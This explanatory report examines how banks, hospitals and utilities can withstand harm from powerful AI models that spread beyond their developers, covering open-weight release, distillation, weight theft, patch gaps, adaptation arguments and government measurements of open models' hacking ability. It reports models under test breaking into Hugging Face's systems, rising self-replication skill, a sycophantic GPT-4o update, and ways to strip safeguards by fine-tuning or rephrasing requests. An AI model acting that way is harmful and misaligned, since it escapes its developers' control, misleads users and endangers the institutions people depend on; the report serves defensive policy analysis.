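# Making banks, hospitals and infrastructure resilient to powerful AI models that spread beyond their developers

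## How AI models spread and why institutions are exposed

Resilience to AI is the ability of a society and its institutions to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that AI systems cause or help people to cause. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report treats resilience as a further layer of defence because developers' safeguards may fail and some harms arise only when a model interacts with other systems, outside any developer's control. It describes existing resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Resilience matters more for banks, hospitals and utilities than for most institutions because millions of people depend on them every day and much of their technology is slow to repair.

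### Open and closed models

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that it uses to turn an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as an app or a website. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call these models "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers don't release the training data and code.

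Open and closed models differ by degree. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models published with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. At one of the closed levels, customers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. This kind of access can be enough to override a closed model's safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI.

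A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models in this respect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

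Hosting sites can stop casual users by deleting a model, but copies stay in circulation. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with deliberately removed safeguards that were published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, under separate accounts and on separate sites.

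Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model because they control both its weights and the software that runs it. Some safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The developer runs these for a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them switched off. Other safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and even ordinary fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes accidentally weakens the refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious.

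The most durable defence found so far is for the developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a later user has less to restore. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It is unclear how far the method can help prevent hacking, because attacking a network requires much the same knowledge as defending one.

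The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now limits serious tampering to well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

### Routes out of the developer's hands

A capability can spread beyond the company that built it in several ways besides publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, lists leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release as channels that a fuller economic model could treat separately. Six routes matter for an institution assessing what it may face: misuse through the developer's own interface, accidents during testing, distillation, theft of weights, independent development by a rival, and publication. What the developer can still do afterwards varies greatly by route.

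Developers have the most control when people misuse a model through its interface. They can watch for suspicious use, close accounts, check who their customers are and improve the filters for everybody at once. These measures can still fail, since users can rephrase a harmful request or break it into innocent-looking steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested up to October 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as another's, when the two models were released six months apart.

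Accidents during testing are a newer concern. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face's systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Such an accident can do damage even if the model's weights never leave the developer's computers. The developer can stop the test, warn the victim and repair the test environment, but it cannot undo the intrusion. It would be worse if a model copied itself to outside computers. In AISI's tests of the skills needed to do this, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although AISI had at that point seen no evidence of a model trying it spontaneously.

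Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a weaker one on a stronger one. Developers routinely do it to make cheap versions of their own models. A competitor can also do it by sending a closed model millions of questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US government has made similar charges, including in an April 2026 White House memo that described "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A later advisory from three US agencies named six Chinese companies, including Z.AI (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

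Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips, so its claims about how much Claude contributed to their progress deserve some caution. Its account of what a developer can do about distillation is more useful here. A developer can detect the pattern, ban the accounts, verify new customers more strictly and share what it learns with other companies, but it cannot take back the answers its model has already given. Bans also don't reliably keep distillers out. One reseller ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

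Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, which would on average be better than anything openly available, and could remove its safeguards in the same way. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. After a theft, the developer can close the breach and call in the authorities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, allows that the authorities might stop the copy spreading if only a few people hold it. However, verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

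A developer has no remedy when another company independently builds a model with similar capabilities, because nothing was taken from it. Rivals are often close together. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company that holds back a dangerous model therefore gains time, but how much depends on how quickly others catch up. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that open-weight developers have been taking roughly half a year to catch up on hacking.

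Publishing a model's weights gives up almost all control over it, so developers have to do nearly everything useful beforehand. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access in stages before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. AISI still found that the model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. Either the curbs were mild or the model started from a very high level. After publication, a developer can look for altered copies on public sites, try to trace them through identifying marks in the weights, and release a better version, though users don't have to switch to it.

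### Flaws, repairs and the time between them

Most of what an attacker does with a capable model involves flaws in other people's software, and four terms describe the process. Suppose a lock maker learns that one of its front-door locks springs open if someone pushes a strip of plastic into the right spot. The weak spot is the vulnerability, and the method of cutting and pushing the strip is the exploit. The maker designs a replacement part, which is the patch, and writes to its customers. Burglars read the letter too, and they can examine the new part to see what it fixes. From then until an owner fits the part, the door is in more danger than it was when nobody knew about the flaw. In software, the patch gap is the time between a repair becoming visible to attackers and its installation on the machines that need it. The main difference from the lock example is that a software attacker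 can try machines all over the world from one desk.

Attackers sometimes find a flaw in software before its maker does. Security specialists call this a zero-day vulnerability. Until the maker fixes it, the software's owner can only rely on other protections, such as additional access controls or intrusion detection.

AI reduces the time, money and skill needed to attack an institution. Finding a flaw and turning it into a working exploit used to take a scarce specialist days or weeks. A model works faster, so the institution has less time to fix the flaw. An attacker can also run as many copies of the model as they can pay for, so attacking a hundred targets no longer takes a hundred people. As the cost per target falls, a small hospital or rural water company that was never worth a week of an expert's time may become worth attacking. Attackers also need less expertise, and this change is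 the easiest to see in test results. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level. By late 2025 they completed 50%, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. Models released since then are considerably more capable.

Defenders can use the same tools. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for flaws or respond to a break-in without depending on a handful of closed providers. But finding flaws faster shortens only the first part of the job, because someone still has to install the repairs.

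### What banks, hospitals and utilities share

These institutions have trouble installing patches. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint warning, published as the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. Their recommendations include faster patching, especially for operational systems with long update cycles, and they call systems their makers no longer support "easy targets".

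Such systems are common in all three sectors. A bank may keep its accounts on software several decades old because replacing it is riskier than leaving it alone. A hospital scanner or a water pump lasts far longer than the software that came with it. Computers that control physical equipment are called operational technology, and their owners hesitate to change them because a faulty update can stop the equipment or make it unsafe.

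The second difficulty is that these institutions cannot easily stop operating. Installing a patch often means restarting a machine, and a power station or an intensive care unit has few quiet hours. Payments can be delayed, but only briefly. UK financial firms have to set an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption to an important service that they judge tolerable. The need to keep running also helps extortionists, because it gives institutions a strong reason to pay.

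Institutions are also exposed through the suppliers they share. Many banks use the same payment processors and cloud companies, many hospitals use the same laboratories and records software, and many utilities buy controllers from the same manufacturers. A shared supplier may well have better security than any of its customers could afford alone. But when it fails, all of them are affected at once, and they can neither patch its systems nor replace it at short notice.

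### Three kinds of threat

The most familiar threat is a deliberate attack using AI, in which a person or government chooses one or many targets and uses a model to do some or all of the work. The model may be closed, open, stolen or distilled. This makes little difference to the victim during the attack, but it determines whether any developer can notice the attacker and cut off their access.

A model can also act without being asked. In the Hugging Face incident, a developer set its models a test and they broke into someone else's systems. This is hard to plan for because security planning usually starts with who might want to attack and why. In this case nobody chose the victim, and threats of prosecution or sanctions can deter the developer at most. The defences are largely the same, however, because fixing a vulnerability blocks intruders from using it whether or not someone directed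 the attack.

The third threat is failure of the AI that an institution itself uses, which requires no intruder. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes how the people who run energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks could come to depend on AI for critical decisions, then act on wrong outputs or lose the service when the AI fails. AISI is also concerned that AI agents reacting to one another could make financial markets less stable. Institutions can better withstand these failures if they can notice errors and carry on without the AI, whereas patching other software does not help.

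In practice these categories overlap, since an attacker may target the institution's own AI. AI also creates a new form of the shared-supplier problem. Tse and colleagues warn that if many institutions build their tools on the same few open-weight models, a flaw in one of those models can cause failures at all of them at once. Each institution then has to install the corrected version itself, whereas the host of a closed model could fix the flaw for every customer at once.

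## The argument that safety cannot rest on AI developers alone

Most proposals for making powerful AI safe concern how developers train and test their models and whom they allow to use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that these proposals cover only one of two ways to reduce harm. The first, which the paper calls capability modification, is for developers and governments to change what models can do or who has access to them. The second, adaptation, is for the rest of society to take the models as given and reduce the harm that results. The distinction comes from climate policy, where some people cut emissions and others build flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues want both, and think that work on the most capable models has focused too much on capability modification.

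### From development to harm

The paper describes five steps by which AI does damage. Someone develops a capability, and it spreads to users. One of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the attempt works, it causes an initial harm, such as an intruder getting into a company's files. That harm then has a wider impact on people's lives, the economy or national security.

Capability modification acts on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the other three steps, with a different kind of measure for each:

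- Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, by denying attackers something they need or by threatening them with punishment.
- Defence makes the initial harm less likely when someone does try.
- Remedy reduces the wider impact once the initial harm has happened.

AI models can cause harm without a malicious user, either through an accident or by acting without instructions, as when models being tested broke into outside companies in 2026.

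### An attack on a payment system

Suppose one company processes card payments for forty banks. A criminal group uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in the company's software, breaks in and locks its computers for ransom. Card payments stop. Shops then lose sales, some people can't buy petrol or medicine, and worried customers start withdrawing cash.

Avoidance would mean making the group less likely to attempt an attack. Police forces that cooperate across borders raise the chance of arrest, and controls on ransom payments make the crime less profitable. The company can also keep its staff's contact details and descriptions of its internal systems off the public internet. Punishment is the weaker approach because it does little against criminals whose government shelters them.

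To defend itself, the company has to assume that someone will try to attack it. It can use the same kind of model as the criminals to search its own software for flaws, and install fixes quickly. It can require a second employee to approve any change to its most sensitive systems. The company and the banks can also warn one another about suspicious activity, since an attacker who fails at one of them may try another.

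Planning for remedy means assuming that card payments have stopped. The banks might have a contract with a second processor, and shops might have terminals that can store payments and settle them later. The company needs clean copies of its records on machines the intruder couldn't reach, and staff who have practised restoring them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest similar measures for other infrastructure, including backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. They also include compensation, which spreads the cost but doesn't restore the service any sooner. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of insurance for victims of financial scams.

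Some measures can fit under more than one heading, depending on what counts as the initial harm. Switching to a second processor is a remedy if the initial harm is the intruder's entry, but a defence if the harm is the stoppage of payments and the second processor takes over within seconds, preventing it. Bernardi and colleagues accept this, and recommend specifying the use, harm or impact of interest before sorting the measures.

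A simple sum shows how the three kinds of measure work together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance that each succeeds, and remedy reduces the loss when one does. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year on companies of this kind, 2% succeed and each success costs £50 million. The expected harm is £100 million a year. If a new model triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, the expected harm rises to £600 million. Halving the loss per success would reduce it to £300 million, while halving all three factors would reduce it to £75 million, which is less than before the model existed.

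The sum is too simple for payments, because a single stoppage of several days could cause a run on a bank, while sixty stoppages of one minute would only be a nuisance. The average loss therefore understates the value of measures that shorten the longest failures.

### Keeping up with new models

No institution can adapt once and be finished, because the models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

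1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones in place, measure how well they work and start again.

They call a society resilient if it can carry out this cycle well. This definition is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers withstanding a shock and recovering from it.

For the payment company, the cycle might begin with news that a model can find flaws in the type of software the company runs. The company would then compare the costs of faster patching and a second processor, buy one or both, and run an exercise to time how long it takes to restore service. Much of the information for the first step has to come from AI developers, who are the first to know what a new model can do.

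Each step can fail. People who could respond may not hear of the risk, or may lack the money, staff or authority to act. Some responses require cooperation between countries. Bernardi and colleagues cite smoking as a warning, because society took decades to act after the harm was widely understood. An institution that takes several years to complete the cycle will be preparing for models that attackers no longer use.

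### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The case for adaptation can take the following form.

1. The cost of building a model with any given capability falls over time, so more developers become able to build one.
2. Some of them will release a dangerous model without lasting safeguards, or lose control of it.
3. Restrictions strict enough to prevent this would block many good uses and require governments to supervise very small organisations, which would be impractical and undesirable.
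4. Therefore, some people who want to do harm will obtain dangerous capabilities.
5. The harm they do depends partly on how well their targets have prepared, and the targets can prepare in time and at a reasonable cost.
6. Therefore, society should adapt to dangerous capabilities as well as trying to restrict them.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are empirical. Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly a judgement about which restrictions do more good than harm. The final step also assumes that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so without an unreasonable burden, which few would dispute.

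There is good evidence that a fixed level of AI capability is getting cheaper to reach. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million worth of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. The leading models, however, now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few companies can build one. Rules that cover only the most advanced models at any given time may therefore stay workable, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, but those tied to a fixed level of capability will apply to more and more organisations, and eventually perhaps to individuals.

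There is also strong evidence that safeguards fail on both open and closed models, and some developers choose not to add them. The French company Mistral has released weights without safeguards so that users could develop their own moderation. Meta first offered its Llama model only to researchers who requested it, but someone leaked it online within a week. This evidence does not show how much harm has followed, and people still dispute how much open-weight models have caused.

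Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, add another reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or for stealing passwords. They conclude that the main defences must be elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers. The argument is convincing for a single request, but less so when a developer can watch an account over weeks, check who the customer is and notice that the same person is also asking about stolen passwords. Developers of open-weight models can't do this when people run the models on their own computers.

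The claim about good uses is stronger for some subjects than for others. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and people who study disease. The conflict is sharper in computer security, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The argument gives no reason to let a capability spread if it has few good uses.

Accidents are a separate reason that safety cannot rest on AI developers alone. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to be a lasting problem. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. If Jackson is right, a bank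 needs a way to keep working through AI failures even if nobody attacks it and every developer is careful.

### If restriction buys only months

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is urgent because rivals and open-weight developers soon catch up with the best closed models, so withholding a capability keeps it scarce only for months. In hacking, the lag has been roughly half a year. A government can use that time to prepare, or it can try to keep the capability scarce permanently, which would require licences for new models, bans on publishing weights and perhaps limits on where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan think these restrictions would have to become stricter as the technology became cheaper, and that one technical breakthrough might still make them fail. They regard investment in resilience as the priority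 in either case.

They mainly dispute that limiting access could serve as the principal defence, but they don't oppose every restriction. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and call US export controls on chips a modest measure.

The argument shows that resilience is needed soon, without showing that it can be built that quickly. A software company may be able to fix a serious flaw in days, but a hospital may have to wait years to replace a scanner whose maker no longer updates it. A lag of six months is too short for the hospital to replace the scanner, so restriction and resilience could both fall short. The hospital would then need cheaper interim measures, such as disconnecting the scanner from the rest of its network.

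Resilience needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and rapid warnings to thousands of organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US federal government is good at these things. Governments find restriction attractive even where it works less well, partly because a president can restrict a few companies with one order, while nobody can order all of a country's hospitals to become secure.

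### How much evidence there is that resilience works

The least certain part of the argument is that institutions can prepare in time and at a reasonable cost. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, found little concrete evidence in its chapter on resilience on how well most measures work against harm from AI. For cyber attacks, it lists multi-factor authentication, regular searches for flaws, networks divided so that an intruder can't reach everything, and offline backups that allow recovery without paying a ransom. Security specialists have used all of these for years against threats that did not involve AI, and it is unclear how well they will work against attackers who are faster and more numerous.

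Some precedents are encouraging. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall from around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped. Kapoor and Narayanan give a closer parallel from the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and teenagers were able to bring down leading shopping sites. The response was better browsers and operating systems, rewards for people who reported flaws, and faster patching, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Later, software makers adopted automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools improved security overall even though attackers could download them too.

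The parallel works best for software companies, because they can repair the flaws they find, while a hospital or water company has to wait for their fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that existing programmes to help defenders are insufficient. Learning from mistakes was also less dangerous on the early internet, because fewer hospitals and power stations depended on it.

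One institution's failure can also disrupt another that is well prepared. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

Resilience is also likely to be underfunded. Everyone benefits a little when a bank or hospital becomes more secure, so each institution has reason to spend less than would be best for society. Bengio and colleagues found that known spending on resilience was small compared with investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute was giving grants totalling up to £4 million to protect societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion was far larger, but it also covered other causes.

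### Measuring resilience

This spending would be easier to judge with a reliable measure of resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that divides a country's condition into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more serious, such as dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers the people and systems that can respond immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies and habits that reduce the risk over the following years. None of the three can be observed directly, so the framework uses measurable indicators of each.

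Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. These are some of the indicators and results for cyber attacks:

| Category | Sample indicators | Results for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use; share of businesses that suffer cyber attacks | 97.1% of people online; 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff attacked, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
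| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals; incident response; how widely organisations install patches | 1.8 million software developers on the platform GitHub; a national response centre open day and night; no figure for patches |
| Adaptive capacity | Use of good security practices; training of future specialists; standards for critical infrastructure | 70% of businesses report taking preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |

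Gandhi and colleagues concluded only that Australia might have room for improvement in a few areas, including government security practices. They had no agreed standard for how much resilience is enough, didn't collect the same data for other countries, and found it hard to get recent figures.

Individual indicators can be misleading. Many people who write software on GitHub know little about security, so their number is a poor guide to how many could help in an emergency. A high rate of attacks could mean that a country is badly defended, or that its businesses are good at noticing attacks. An international index put Australia in its top group for cyber security in the same year that only 15% of government bodies met the required standard. The speed of patching is probably the most useful indicator on the list for the threats that AI makes worse, but it is the only one without an Australian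 figure.

The framework is meant for countries, but Gandhi and colleagues think others could adapt it to a city or sector. For a hospital, vulnerability might include the share of its equipment that runs on unsupported software. Coping capacity might be the number of hours it can treat emergency patients with its computers off, and adaptive capacity might be the money it has set aside to replace old systems. A timed exercise could measure those hours fairly directly. Counting successful attacks is less informative, because a year without any may only mean that nobody tried.

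### Harms that nobody can absorb

A payment company can restore its records from a backup, but some harms would destroy the institutions responsible for repairs. AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives a reason to worry about such harms in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's assumptions about its limits will no longer hold. If so, defences that work against criminals using current models might fail completely. Bernardi and colleagues also accept that some damage could be permanent if institutions react too slowly.

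One reply is that resilience includes preventing harm as well as absorbing it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that securing critical infrastructure helps against an AI system that disobeys its developer just as it helps against a criminal. That is true as long as the defences hold, but the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will become capable enough to overcome such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a few resilience measures could backfire. For example, publishing powerful models so that all defenders can use them might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

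Given this objection, resilience alone is not an adequate plan against the most extreme dangers. Offline backups and faster patching are still useful, whether or not AI soon begins to improve itself.

It also applies on a smaller scale. Society can absorb either loss, but while a bank can refund stolen money, a hospital can't undo the death of a patient who waited too long for treatment. Hospitals therefore have more reason than banks to put their effort into defence and into keeping care going during an attack.

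### Who pays

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. A hospital manager could reasonably see this as the main objection, because the developer earns money from its model while the hospital pays for extra security staff and new equipment. Bengio and colleagues support part of this complaint, writing that developers bear only some of the harm their products could cause and have limited incentive to invest in resilience.

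Jackson offers a partial answer, arguing that companies and countries able to withstand AI accidents will keep more of the benefits of AI and may overtake rivals that adopted it first. This gives a large bank a commercial reason to pay for its own preparations, but gives much less reason to a rural water company with no rivals and little money. Jackson explicitly sets aside the question of how costs and benefits are shared.

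A better answer is that the institution doing the work need not pay for it. Only a hospital can patch its own computers, but a government could help pay from general taxation or charge AI developers for the work. Bengio and colleagues mention tax credits, government purchasing, insurance and legal liability as ways to shift the cost. They also suggest that governments could persuade developers to give defenders early or discounted access to their models. Some resilience measures do impose costs on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2025 list of measures includes transparency requirements and duties to report harmful incidents.

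However, making developers liable for harm works worst for the models they can no longer control. If a criminal uses an open-weight model that someone else has altered, it is unclear who should be responsible, and the victim may never find out which model was used. A general levy on developers would avoid the need to trace each attack, but it would charge careful and careless developers alike and would be hard to collect from foreign ones.

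### Whether slowing or banning AI would cost less

There are only a few frontier developers but many thousands of banks, hospitals and utilities, so it might be cheaper to stop the developers from releasing dangerous models than to protect everyone from them. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who they say takes a similar position. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because new dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

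Kapoor and Narayanan reply that enforcement is burdensome too. Controlling the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. Restrictions also do harm that is easy to overlook. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. Had it succeeded, online shopping and banking would have been much harder to secure.

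This reply is a strong argument against trying to keep existing capabilities scarce, because people have already downloaded open-weight models that can help with hacking, and a ban on new models would not remove them. It is a weaker argument against slowing the development of the next generation, because frontier models still need very large numbers of advanced chips, which are something of a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience would be far less burdensome than strict control, but they don't quantify either burden, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement.

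Slowing AI is also compatible with preparing for it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China combine mutual restraint with resilience rather than threaten each other with preventive war. Slower AI development would give hospitals more time to replace their equipment, which would reduce the harm to them if that restraint broke down.

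### What developers still have to do

The premises about falling costs and failing safeguards support the claim that developers are not enough, so a bank or hospital needs its own defences even if the leading AI companies behave well. They don't support the different claim that developers matter less and that society should move its attention and money away from what developers do.

Bernardi and colleagues make only the first claim. Their recommendations include testing models before deployment, having outsiders scrutinise developers' decisions, and releasing models in stages so that others have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the models, and that most attempts to keep AI in a few hands make society less resilient. One of their reasons is the danger of flaws that many users share, as when worms spread through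 Windows computers in the 2000s. This is a good argument against giving a few companies lasting control of AI, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should test a model properly or wait a few months before publishing its weights.

In the payment example, a developer's safeguards reduce the number of attempts, and the company's own precautions reduce the chance that each one succeeds. Expected harm depends on the product of the two, so each measure is useful even when the other is in place. If safeguards stop half of all attempts, the expected harm falls by half, however well the company has prepared. Developers also control some of the time available for preparation, and that time helps a software company more than a hospital with old equipment.

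## How soon freely downloadable models match the best closed ones at hacking

The time a developer gains by holding back a dangerous model depends on the open-weight lag, which is how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. For hacking, most estimates made in 2026 fall between four and seven months. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done much of the testing.

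### The British measurement of July 2026

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

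GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. It did about as well at each of the four difficulty levels, not just on average. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test used a simulated computer network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones, which imitates a company with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, ending up about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been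 among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months, so open-weight developers seem to have been catching up. AISI trusts the range result less than the short-task result because it has fewer ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is too hard or because the model loses track of a long plan. An attacker might be able to fix the second problem with better software for steering the model.

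The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. An attacker with many targets may care about price as much as skill, and about 70 full runs with V4-Pro cost the same as one with Opus.

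AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker could probably get slightly more from them than AISI measured. The ranges also had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network. But it affects open and closed models alike, so it probably distorts estimates of the lag less than estimates of the absolute danger.

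AISI said it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking skill that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Anthropic at first shared Mythos Preview only with selected organisations.

### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. CAISI combines results from several sets of tasks into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance.

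GLM-5.2 was much further behind the very best models. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the flawed software together with the repair, similar to a real attacker's position during a patch gap, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

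GLM-5.2's safeguards made little difference. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench it scored 32% and never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not use these results to estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails the leading models.

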